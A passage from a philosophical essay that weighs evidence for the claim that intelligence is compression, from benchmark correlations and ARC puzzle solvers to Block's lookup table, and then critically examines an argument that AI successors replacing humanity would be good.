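Some of the tests also come close to measuring compression directly. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues had each model assign a probability to every answer option as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options, and took the most probable one as its answer. They did this to avoid rewarding models that had practised the multiple-choice format. But a model that gives high probabilities to correct sentences will both compress well and do well on this kind of test, so it isn't surprising that compression and scores agree. The coding and mathematics results are stronger evidence, because those tests typically require a model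 to write a working program or reach the right number.

The correlation also depends on which text is compressed. It was significantly weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing short Python programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers fit the scores better than compression of either alone. So bits per character seems to measure how well a model has learned a particular subject, rather than one general ability.

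The study also covers only *base models*, which have finished pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants. Huang and colleagues excluded assistants because they no longer model arbitrary text. The results do not cover abilities that developers add after pretraining, for instance by reinforcement learning.

Within these limits, a developer could use the correlation to roughly estimate a new base model's average score before running any benchmark. About three million characters of text are enough for a stable result. Anyone can collect fresh text that no existing model has seen, whereas good exam questions take a long time to write and may leak.

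### Solving puzzles by describing them briefly

Another way to test the compression thesis is to build a system that only looks for short descriptions and see whether it can solve problems. This avoids the shoe-size difficulty, since the researcher chooses what the system minimises. Such experiments usually use ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles like those in IQ tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) proposed choosing among possible models of a puzzle by the minimum description length principle.

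*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) applies the principle with a neural network. Its system, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters and is not trained before it is given a puzzle. It looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing grid. The program may print anything in the missing grid, but if the shortest way to print the known grids is to use the hidden rule, that rule will also fill in the missing one correctly.

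Searching through all short programs would take far too long, so CompressARC considers only programs in which a network turns random numbers into coloured grids. The description gets longer with the information needed to choose suitable numbers instead of random ones, and with the information needed to correct the known grids wherever the network gets them wrong. The system adjusts the numbers and the network together over 2,000 steps to reduce the total length.

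Liao and Gu tracked CompressARC as it worked on a puzzle in which lines divide the grid into boxes and the colour of each outer box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps, it had copied the dividing lines into its answer. By step 200 it was filling the boxes with blobs of colour, and by step 350 most of the blobs had the right colours for their directions. At the end, nearly all the information left in its numbers was about where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, much as a person would explain the rule.

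With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a contest based on the benchmark, lists the work as the third-place paper award winner. Memorised answers can't explain the result, because the system was given only the puzzle it was solving, without the solution. A more conventional network that Liao and Gu trained on each puzzle's example pairs solved 0.75%.

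The two networks also had different designs, so the difference in their results may not be due to compression. CompressARC's network treats rotated, reflected or colour-swapped versions of a puzzle as the same puzzle, and has special operations for moving things across a grid. Liao and Gu call this design "heavily engineered", and used the benchmark's training puzzles to improve it. So people supplied much of the knowledge about what such puzzles are like, and the system doesn't include the length of the design in what it minimises. A better comparison would keep the same network and remove only the penalty for long descriptions.

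CompressARC also minimises only a rough measure of program length. The measure leaves out the network's parameters, which take up the same space whatever their values, so the network can store some information in them without increasing the measured length. Liao and Gu found that the system worked better when they gave errors in the known grids more weight than the other bits. These shortcuts are reasonable, but they mean CompressARC shows what an approximate search for short descriptions can do with a lot of help from its design.

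A hand-written program that searches through possible rules, without learning anything, solved 40% of a different, private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI's o3, a language model trained on enormous amounts of data, reached 87.5% on a third set in 2024. The sets aren't strictly comparable, but 20% is clearly not a high score, and it is notable because the system had so little to learn from.

### Which claim the evidence supports

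These experiments are good evidence for the measure claim, that compression tracks intelligence, when comparing base language models on text that matches the tasks. A wider version of the claim would require compression to predict ability across very different kinds of system, such as language models, cmix and people. Huang and colleagues didn't test that, and differences in coding and in how one counts parameters would make a fair test hard.

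The evidence is weaker for the component claim, that compression is a necessary part of intelligence. Every model in the correlation study learned by reducing its code length, so the study included no equally capable models that had learned another way. CompressARC is more direct evidence, but it shows at most that looking for short descriptions can be enough to solve some puzzles, not that nothing else would work. The hand-written search seems to be a counterexample. A defender could reply that any short rule that reproduces all the examples is a compressed description of them, whether or not the program counted bits. This is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test, because almost any success at finding a general rule would then count as compression.

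No result here favours the identity claim, that intelligence is compression, over the two weaker claims, because all three predict that better language models will compress better. Evidence specifically for the identity claim would have to show that systems that compress equally well are equally intelligent, however they were built and whatever else they can do.

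## Where compression and intelligence come apart

If intelligence is compression, two systems that compress equally well must be equally intelligent, and neither can become more intelligent without compressing better. The AI researcher Jack Rae defended this view in a 2023 talk, "Compression for AGI". According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), he argued that compression is a synonym for intelligence, not just a correlate of it. One clear case in which either changes without the other would refute this claim. Critics have proposed several such cases, and defenders have good replies to most of them, but each reply changes the claim slightly.

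### Gzip and the stenographer

Gzip reduces enwik9 to about a third of its size, but nobody thinks it understands Wikipedia. One reply is that intelligence comes in degrees. Gzip's file is almost three times the size of the Hutter Prize record, so if intelligence is compression, gzip is much less intelligent than the winners. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, add that even a zip program has modest expectations, because it picks up repeated strings and common symbols, which are real though shallow patterns.

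That seems a fair answer for gzip, but Queloz and Beckmann also give a harder case. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler reduced his records to three laws. An ingenious stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand. Kepler could predict where Venus would be the next year and the stenographer could not, because Kepler used regularities in the planets' motion while the stenographer used regularities in the notation.

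Suppose each entry in Brahe's catalogue takes 100 bits, 60 for the wording and 40 for the position. If shorthand saves 30 bits on the wording and Kepler's laws save 30 bits on the position, both versions take 70 bits per entry. If the savings carry over to next year's catalogue, both methods predict it equally well, since they give the whole catalogue the same probability. But shorthand helps predict how Brahe will write, while Kepler's laws help predict what he will see. The number of bits saved doesn't show which of these structures someone has grasped. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because someone can compress the same data by grasping very different structures.

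A defender can argue that the best possible compressor would need to use both kinds of regularity, since missing any would leave the data less compressed than it could be. Hutter similarly claims that the ultimate compressor finds all regularities. On this argument, the claim that compression is intelligence applies to an ideal compressor rather than to real ones.

### A universe in a few kilobytes

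The ideal compressor of enwik9 may be a program that simulates the universe. In a thought experiment in the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter supposes that the universe is computable and began in a simple state. A short program could then simulate its whole history, including the people who wrote Wikipedia. The program would need about 100 bits to locate enwik9 in the simulation and roughly 10,000 bits to interpret and print it. Hutter puts the total at "possibly only a few KiloByte", tens of thousands of times smaller than the record of 111 MB. If quantum events are truly random, the program would also have to record those that affected the text, which could make it much longer.

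Such a program would compress enwik9 better than any contestant's entry so far, but it would be useless to anyone with limited time, because it would have to simulate billions of years of physics to fill in one missing word in an article about a river. Someone who studied its few kilobytes of code would learn some physics but nothing about rivers or English.

With unlimited time, neither finding a short program that prints a text nor running it takes intelligence. Hutter notes that one could approach the ultimate compression of enwik9 by "dovetailing" through all programs. The procedure runs the first program for a step, then the first two for a step each, then the first three, and so on, so a program that never stops cannot hold up the others. Whenever a program prints enwik9, the procedure keeps it if it is the shortest so far. The instructions fit on a page, and the search would eventually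 find a program at least as short as any a human could write, without learning anything about the text.

Nobody has unlimited time, of course, so a defender would do better to say that intelligence is compression within limits.

### Putting a price on time

One way to include time is *Levin complexity*, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time τ to its length:

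ℓ(p) + log2 τ(p).

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, suggests a measure of this form for compressors. One extra bit of program length counts as much as doubling the running time. This weighting makes sense if someone has to search for the program. There are twice as many strings of 21 bits as of 20, so each extra bit roughly doubles the length of the search, as does doubling the time each program gets to run.

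Levin's formula penalizes slow programs very little, though. Hutter calculates that it adds only about 21 bits more for a program that runs for 30 days than for one that runs for a second, and he says that a contest would need a much stronger penalty. If the program that simulates the universe took 10^120 steps, the formula would add about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, and the program would still be far smaller than the record. Only a hard time limit, like the one in the prize's rules, excludes it.

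Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a hard limit into the theory. They consider only models that can generate data and calculate probabilities within a time T. Among these they choose the program P that gives the shortest two-part code for the data X:

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)].

Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, short for epistemic complexity, and the average length of the encoded data its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure an observer can learn in the time allowed, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. A file of randomly generated passwords has a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity. A plain colour gradient has little of either. Photographs of animals have a good deal of epiplexity.

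Pseudorandom generators, which are used in encryption, show how this differs from Levin's approach. They stretch a short random key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If a generator turns a 256-bit key into a million bits, a short, fast program containing the key can print the string, so the string has low Kolmogorov and Levin complexity. But an observer who doesn't know the key can hardly shorten the string. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the string's length, the time-bounded entropy of such output is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to zero. The result depends on such generators existing, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.

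A time limit can also make a longer model better. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die by a few simple rules, and some patterns travel across the grid and collide. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules to predict the grid, but one with little time does better to learn the kinds of moving pattern and what happens when they meet, even though this takes more bits than the rules do. Similarly, DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero reached superhuman strength using no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. Anyone with enough computation could regenerate its large network from that short description, so by Kolmogorov's measure it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues think this conclusion is clearly wrong, and they seem right.

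Limited compression is therefore a much better candidate for intelligence than unlimited compression, but it still doesn't always accompany ability. Finzi and colleagues report that when the same data is presented in a different order, a model can have a worse training loss yet learn more structure, which helps it on unfamiliar kinds of data. They also warn that epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to that task.

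### What reinforcement learning changes

The close correlation between compression and benchmark scores was found in base models. Developers now usually train such models further by reinforcement learning. For example, the model writes out its reasoning and answer to a mathematics problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes outputs with correct answers more likely. This procedure does not reward the model for predicting human text.

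*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a Transformer had to say whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The training text mixed long and short sequences. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, throughout next-token training. It began to rise as soon as reinforcement learning started, and the model's answers grew longer at the same time.

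In a simplified version, 10% of the training texts work through the bits one at a time and reach the right answer, while 90% jump straight to an answer that the model can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. A model that reproduces this mixture perfectly is right 55% of the time. If reinforcement learning then makes it write out the working 99% of the time, it is right 99.5% of the time. But it now gives the short form a probability of only 1%, although 90% of the training texts use it. The model therefore answers more accurately but compresses the original mixture less well, needing about 5.5 more bits per text.

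Something like this happens in real language models. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that the perplexity of a base model's own solutions, both right and wrong, rose during reinforcement learning. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the bits per token, so the solutions took more bits to encode. Scores improved on problems the base model had often solved and got worse on problems it had rarely solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reviews other work in which training after pretraining raised a model's main score but made its outputs less varied. Human writing is varied, so such a model will probably encode it less well, though a loss of variety is only indirect evidence of that.

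There are also hints that models similarly good at predicting text can differ in other respects. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) lists two small models with almost identical perplexities on news articles, 19.8 and 19.9. A reward model, which rates the quality of outputs, gave them average scores of 0.35 and 2.58. This comparison is weak evidence because the models divide text into different tokens, and a reward model's rating isn't a test of intelligence.

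Defenders of the compression thesis can answer that reinforcement learning only brings out what the compressor already contained. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers to each of two competition problems from a base model and from a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model already gave the trained model's answers a high probability. In wider tests, the base model could solve a broader range of problems than the trained model. They conclude that this kind of training adds no fundamentally new reasoning ability.

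*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a later study of chess, also supports the defenders. Researchers trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on artificial examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's pretraining loss was a good predictor of its final performance on the puzzles. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster.

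So good compression seems to prepare a model for later learning, but the prediction holds only for a given amount of reinforcement learning. Two copies of the same pretrained model have the same pretraining loss, but the copy that gets more training on puzzles can end up better at them. The base model in the study by Yue and colleagues also needed many attempts. This matters because a student who solves a problem on the first try is normally more able than one who solves it within a hundred tries, unless the second student can tell which try was right.

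### The reply that the data have changed

A stronger reply is that a model trained by reinforcement learning still compresses, but compresses different data. As a model gets better at the odd-or-even questions, it also gets better at compressing a list of the correct answers. A model that guesses needs one bit per answer, while one that gives the correct answer a probability of 99.5% needs less than a hundredth of a bit.

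Some training methods score reasoning by how well it improves compression. *RLP* (2025) has a model write a short thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text, and rewards the thought according to how much it shortens the code for that token. After further training, a small Qwen model trained with RLP scored on average 8% higher, in relative terms, than one trained without it, and 7% higher than one given only more ordinary pretraining. *OPERA* (2026) scores a piece of reasoning by whether it lowers the perplexity of a reference answer. If the reasoning raises the answer's probability from 1/1,024 to 1/4, it saves eight bits. A receiver with the same model and the same random numbers could generate the same reasoning, so the sender wouldn't have to transmit it, though generating it would take time.

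In both methods, someone fixes the text or the reference answers in advance, so a shorter code is a real achievement. Without that condition, the reply is too easy, because every system is an ideal compressor of its own outputs. Suppose a base model solves a problem 20% of the time, and reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 36. The model is then right 90% of the time, and no predictor can encode its answers in fewer bits on average than the model itself can. If the trainer had rewarded wrong answers just as strongly, the model would be wrong more than 99% of the time and would still be an ideal compressor of its own answers.

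As with the agent whose reward was reversed, compression alone doesn't distinguish the good model from the bad one. They differ in which answers they make probable, and the trainer determined that by choosing the reward. The reply therefore keeps the claim that intelligence is compression by adding the condition that the system must compress the right data, but it doesn't explain what makes data right.

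### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that behaviour, however good, cannot settle whether something is intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others. He rejects the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say.

Block's counterexample is a machine that stores every sensible conversation lasting up to an hour. When the judge in a Turing test types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It would pass by looking up its replies. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system processes information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often treat this example, nicknamed "Blockhead", as a decisive objection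 to purely behavioural tests.

Nobody could build the machine. If an hour's conversation has 10,000 characters, each carrying about one bit of information, the table would have to store roughly 2^10,000 conversations, a number with more than 3,000 digits. A defender of the identity claim can argue from this size that the table seems stupid because it is about the least compressed way to hold a conversation. People can do it with something as small as a brain because they have found regularities in language and the world.

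I find this explanation attractive, but it fits badly with the formal theory behind the compression thesis. The Legg–Hutter measure doesn't depend on an agent's inner workings, so over the hour the table would score as highly as a person who gave the same replies. We therefore have to either call the table intelligent, although it compresses nothing, or give up the measure and defend the identity claim in some other way.

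Code length has the same problem if it leaves out the model's size. A huge table of probabilities could match a language model's predictions on every text up to some length, and so compress those texts equally well. Counting size would rule out the table, but a model's rank would then depend on how much text it has to compress, as Chinchilla's did.

Block's example doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence because it doesn't compress, either. He also imagines Martians who behave as people do but whose minds work quite differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Many kinds of processing could therefore count as intelligent. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami rejects Block's argument altogether. He holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not the process behind it. If he is right, the machine's failure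 to compress doesn't explain why it lacks intelligence.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

A master chess player and a beginner who learns unusually fast are impressive in different ways. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks intelligence is what the fast beginner has. He defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. For each task, the score is roughly

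skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

*Priors* are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives. *Generalisation difficulty* is high when the simplest solution that works in training must be changed a lot to work in new situations. Chollet weights each task by its value and averages the results. If two systems with negligible priors reach the same skill, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 1,000, he counts the first as a hundred times more intelligent on that task. The finished programs might still be identical, and would then compress any new data equally well.

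Chollet also thinks that preparing for an uncertain future is "antagonistic to policy compression", where policy compression means keeping only the shortest rule that would have worked in the past. In his example, a program has to label points on a line. It is given two labelled points, −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. One of the shortest rules that fits is to label points above zero true and all others false. The next point is −0.1, which is true, so the rule fails. A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, although it is longer. Similarly, Chollet argues that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest behaviour that would have earned the most sweets so far would be badly prepared for the next ten years.

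The example about points doesn't show which program is better, because two points are too few and the short rule would have done better if the label had been false. The theory of compression also doesn't require a system to discard everything but the shortest rule. Solomonoff's predictor keeps the longer programs that fit, and a compressor that learns as it goes may store all the data it has seen. Chollet has a good objection, but only to a narrow kind of compression that most defenders of the thesis don't propose.

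Chollet's definition is in some ways close to theirs. He measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty with Kolmogorov complexity. The Hutter Prize also counts built-in knowledge against a contestant and favours programs that learn a lot from limited data, which is much of what he wants to reward.

The prize lacks Chollet's weighting by value. He says that this weighting is subjective and that researchers should concentrate on tasks relevant to humans, so something other than compression again has to determine what is worth learning. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the "one true" definition of intelligence, so the identity claim isn't refuted just because it conflicts with his. But his definition is reasonable, and under it equally good compressors can differ greatly in intelligence.

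### What remains of the thesis

The identity claim is false as Rae stated it. A model can get better at solving problems while its code for the original text gets longer, and a useless program can have a very short code. One could repair the claim by saying that intelligence is the compression of the right data, within limits on time and size. This may well be true, but much of the disagreement about intelligence then becomes disagreement about which data is right.

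The component claim is better supported. Reinforcement learning worked better in the chess study when pretraining had gone well, and a mind that had found no regularities would be something like Block's table. Neither point proves that every intelligent system must compress, though it is hard to describe a practical one that doesn't. The measure claim also still holds for systems of the same kind with similar training, but it becomes unreliable when their later training differs.

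The argument for succession depends on the identity claim, because it substitutes "compression" for "intelligence" in a statement about intrinsic value. It isn't enough for compression to be a necessary part of intelligence or a good indicator of it.

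## Does the value of intelligence pass to compression

The argument for succession depends on both the identity claim and line 2, the premise that intelligence is good in itself. People who welcome AI successors presumably believe something like line 2, so it is worth examining what they say they value and whether that includes compression.

### What successionists say they value

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicts that AI systems or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed us, and then says how people should feel about it. He argued for the prediction in four steps on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025: no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should go, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

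Sutton then asked listeners to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees a change as large as the appearance of stars, planets or life. Until now, he said, intelligent beings have come about by replication, which people can do without understanding how it works. In future, intelligent beings will design others and know how they work. He thinks people can choose to be proud of these AIs as their offspring or to be horrified by them.

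In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton recommends embracing this development with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and NUS News quotes him calling its outcome an "unalloyed good". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also has a moral reason, which is that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. So Sutton values understanding, design and the freedom of AI systems, but he doesn't mention compression in any of these statements.

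Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor". He defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself", according to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. This definition tests what someone would accept without saying what is good, and people with very different values could apply it. Faggella has interviewed guests about what would make a successor worthy, including Sutton in The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. The title of his interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, The Trajectory's *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness the condition. Some people who attend his events reject the idea altogether. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes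 a symposium on worthy successors at which Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress, bases its case on physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) argues that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture free energy, the energy available to do work, and turn it into entropy. Life replicates because more organisms do this faster, and intelligence helps organisms find patterns they can use to get resources. It recommends following this "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, whether biological or not. Finding patterns is close to compression, but in this account the patterns are valuable only for the resources they bring.

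*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) mentions compression only to explain why a society of software minds might look like noise from outside, since perfectly compressed data are indistinguishable from random data. It does not value compression for its own sake, though Marcus Hutter might seem the person most likely to do so. He predicts that life will become less valuable once minds are cheap to copy, much as machines reduced the value of physical labour. He writes that governments will stop paying his salary when a digital version of him can do the same research almost for free. He thinks it may then be ethically acceptable to freeze, alter or even kill AIs that are abundant or have backups.

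This fits badly with the idea that intelligence is good in itself. If it were, the thousandth copy of a mind would be as good as the first, however easy it was to make, just as a headache is no less bad because millions of other people have one. Hutter's examples mostly concern what people will pay for or make an effort to protect, which does depend on scarcity. He doesn't try to say which futures are desirable, because he considers that "necessarily subjective". He only asks whether there might be a universal value, such as diversity or the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it.

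None of these people argues that AI successors would be good because they compress better. Jürgen Schmidhuber comes closer when he proposes that compression progress makes data interesting, but that is a theory of curiosity and beauty. The four-line argument is therefore a reconstruction that nobody quoted here has to defend. It is still worth testing because Jack Rae asserted the first line and the hope for ever smarter civilisations is close to the second, and anyone who holds both needs a reason not to accept the third.

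### Is intelligence good in itself?

Immanuel Kant denied that intelligence is good without qualification. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that understanding, wit and judgement can be extremely harmful in someone with a bad will, and that a scoundrel's coolness makes him worse as well as more dangerous. A defender of line 2 can reply that the scoundrel's intelligence is still good in itself, though the harm he does with it far outweighs that good. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the world is better in one respect if a poisoner is clever than if he is stupid and does the same harm.

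Another test is to imagine a universe containing only an unconscious machine that solves harder and harder problems for no one's benefit. Someone who thinks this universe is worthless probably values conscious thought, not intelligence as such.

Some writers who look forward to machine intelligence assume that high intelligence won't occur without consciousness. Hutter believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* treats consciousness as something intelligence reaches beyond a certain scale, and dismisses worries about highly intelligent "zombies", arguing that evolution would favour conscious minds. If these assumptions are right, high intelligence is a reliable sign of something good. But someone who thought intelligence good in itself wouldn't need them, since a zombie's intelligence would have value too.

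Common accounts of moral standing also give little support to line 2. *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three. On the first, a being matters because of its pleasures and pains, so a machine with vastly more happiness than a person might deserve much more weight. On the second, it matters because of its rational capacities, such as the ability to think abstractly about our duties to one another. On the third, it matters because it can flourish in activities such as intimate friendship. Only the second is about something like intelligence, and thinking about duties seems a richer ability than predicting the next symbol.

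### Swapping one name for another

Line 3 replaces "intelligence" with "compression". This relies on the rule that if two names refer to the same thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true of it under the other. Water is H2O, and water boils at 100 °C at sea level, so H2O does too. The rule applies only to identities. "Kepler is an astronomer" doesn't state an identity, so Kepler's discovery of three laws of planetary motion doesn't imply that every astronomer discovered them. If intelligence is only one kind of compression, compression in general may lack the value that intelligence has.

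Even when two terms name the same thing, swapping them fails in sentences about how someone thinks of that thing. In 1700, people knew that water puts out fires, but nobody knew that H2O does, because nobody had heard of H2O. "Value" works like "know" here. If line 2 means only that certain people value intelligence for its own sake, line 3 doesn't follow. Someone who values intelligence may never have thought about file sizes, and may find on reflection that they don't care about them. This matters if Hutter is right that what is desirable is subjective, because then there may be no value apart from what people value.

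Suppose instead that goodness is like a boiling point, a feature that things have regardless of what anyone thinks of them. The swap can still fail, depending on what makes the thing good. Water is good for a thirsty person because it relieves thirst, but steam is also H2O and doesn't relieve it. If intelligence is good because of the understanding or awareness that comes with it in people, compression without understanding or awareness may be worth nothing.

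A defender can avoid this problem by insisting that intelligence is good simply as intelligence, whatever comes with it. Line 3 then follows from lines 1 and 2. But this gives up most of people's reasons for thinking intelligence is good, including the insight, awareness and achievements they associate with it.

The identity also adds no new reason to value anything. Learning that water is H2O gave nobody a better reason to drink it, though it revealed other sources, such as the water that forms when hydrogen burns. Similarly, someone who already values intelligence could use line 1 to find more of it, perhaps in machines they had overlooked. But someone who doubts that intelligence is good would get no reason from line 1 to change their mind, because all the value in line 3 comes from line 2.

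The argument also can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises. Someone who is 60% sure of line 1 and 70% sure of line 2 should be only 42% sure that both are true, if the two are independent.

### The argument in reverse

The argument can also count against its own premises. Running gzip on a holiday video before deleting it seems to have no value in itself, but it would have some if compression were intrinsically good. So either intelligence isn't compression, or it isn't intrinsically good.

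One reply is that the run has value, but only a tiny amount. The amount is hard to keep tiny if value lies in bits saved. Gzip saves about 5.4 billion bits on the Wikipedia extract enwik9. In the earlier example, Kepler's laws saved 30 bits on each entry in Brahe's catalogue, which would be 300,000 bits for 10,000 entries. One run of gzip would then be worth about 18,000 times as much as the laws of planetary motion. A defender could count only bits that are hard to save, or only those that come from deep regularities. But then much of the value depends on difficulty or depth, and a good compressor is valuable only if the bits it saves meet that condition.

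Another reply is that gzip compresses too poorly to count as intelligent, so it has none of the value of intelligence. This requires a threshold below which compression has no value. But then compression as such isn't intrinsically good, and the defender has to explain what changes at the threshold. Answering that compression becomes intelligence there would be circular for someone who thinks intelligence is just compression.

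The gzip example doesn't show which premise to drop. The previous section gave separate reasons to reject line 1, but the example should also make a defender of line 2 uneasy. Many people who see no value in a gzip run would also see none in a game played by the chess computer Deep Blue with nobody watching, and playing chess is a much better example of intelligence than running gzip.

### Does compression explain why intelligence is good?

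A defender could give up the claim that intelligence is identical to compression and say instead that compression explains why intelligence is good. People admire Kepler because he found the order in a mass of observations, and a good compressor also finds order.

The extra premise is that whatever explains why something is good is itself good, but this isn't always true. Friction between the bow and the string helps explain why a violin sounds beautiful, but the friction isn't beautiful. Similarly, compression could explain how a mind comes to understand things without having the value that understanding has.

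In a better version of the argument, compression is the feature that makes intelligence good. On this view, compression doesn't get its value from intelligence, so the defender no longer needs either of the first two lines. But this premise assumes that compression is good, which the argument was supposed to show.

One can test the premise by comparing cases that involve equal compression but differ in other ways. Kepler and the stenographer saved the same number of bits, so if compression is what makes their achievements valuable, those achievements are equally good. Anyone who thinks Kepler's is better must value something else as well, such as knowledge of the planets. This fits the philosopher Thomas Hurka's view that knowledge is itself a good.

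### Compression as an agent's function

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the good of a thing with a function lies in performing that function well. A good flute player, for example, plays the flute well. To find the function of a human being, he set aside taking in food and growing, which people share with plants, and perceiving, which they share with animals. That left activity that involves reason, so he concluded that the human good is a lifetime of such activity, done well. Modern perfectionists similarly hold that a good life develops what is central to human nature.

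Applied to compression, the same argument would be that compressing is the characteristic activity of an intelligent agent, so the agent's good lies in doing it well. It needs at least three extra premises: that compression is the agent's function, that performing a function well is good for the thing that has it, and that this good gives others a reason to create more such agents.

Compression is a poor candidate for the human function by Aristotle's method. He set aside growth because plants also grow, and compression is not unique to humans either, since programs such as gzip do it. Even in Hutter's theory of intelligence, an agent needs goals as well as a compressor. Compression is a more plausible function for a base language model, because developers train it to minimise code length. But the developers gave it that purpose, and they usually train it for others afterwards.

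The second premise is doubtful because "good" can mean different things. A good knife cuts well, but cutting isn't good *for* the knife, which has no interests. Another difficulty is that reason isn't the only thing distinctive of human beings. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that making fire, damaging the environment and killing things for fun are too, and Aristotle's method doesn't explain why reason should guide our lives and these shouldn't. Perfectionists can look for what is essential to human nature instead of what is distinctive of it, but they still have to explain why developing what is essential is good.

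Even if the first two premises are true, the third is hard to establish. If the human good lies in compressing well, then people should learn mathematics, look for patterns and understand as much as they can, which is a reason to improve schools. But Aristotle's argument is about what is good for a being of a given kind, so it gives no reason to replace that kind of being with another.

### Following the universe

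Perhaps compression is good because nature tends towards it. Organisms that notice regularities find more food and avoid more predators, so evolution may favour better compressors. Someone might argue from this tendency to a claim about value by appealing to Sutton's "point of view of the universe" or the accelerationists' "will of the universe".

David Hume described the gap in this reasoning in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality make statements about what is the case, then suddenly begin to say what ought to be. He thought they should explain how the second kind of statement could follow from the first, since it expresses a new relation. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes the same shift when it says that one goal is to acknowledge the physical principle and "help its acceleration", since the physics doesn't imply that anyone should help.

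The argument needs the premise that whatever nature tends towards is good, which has unwelcome consequences. A reader commenting under the notes imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills her body to feed younger living things. The doctor's explanation of the nitrogen cycle could be perfectly correct without giving her any reason to die.

It isn't clear that nature tends towards compression. Hutter observes that bacteria are very good at surviving and replicating without being very intelligent. He expects competition among software minds to favour those that want computing resources, and he thinks their world would be neither heaven nor hell for them. Anyone who treats what nature favours as a guide to what is good would also have to welcome the fight over resources.

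Sutton avoids part of this problem by keeping his forecast separate from his judgement. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that succession could have good or bad outcomes, and that how to regard AI successors feels to him like a choice. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good, any more than the certainty of death makes death good. His optimism needs other reasons, such as the value of understanding how minds work and his view that the world is currently "pretty bad".

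Hume's point shows that an argument from facts to values needs a premise connecting them, but not that every such premise is false. Most people accept the premise "pain is bad", for example, which connects the fact that an injury hurts with a reason to treat it. "Whatever nature tends towards is good" is a poor premise because it implies that too many things are good.

### Could "good" mean compression?

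Defining "good" as "compresses well" would close Hume's gap by making the step from fact to value trivial, but G. E. Moore argued against all definitions of this type in *Principia Ethica* (1903). It makes no sense to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. But one can still sensibly ask whether a process that saves many bits is good. Moore concluded that "good" can't mean the same as any description of this kind. Philosophers call this the *open question argument*.

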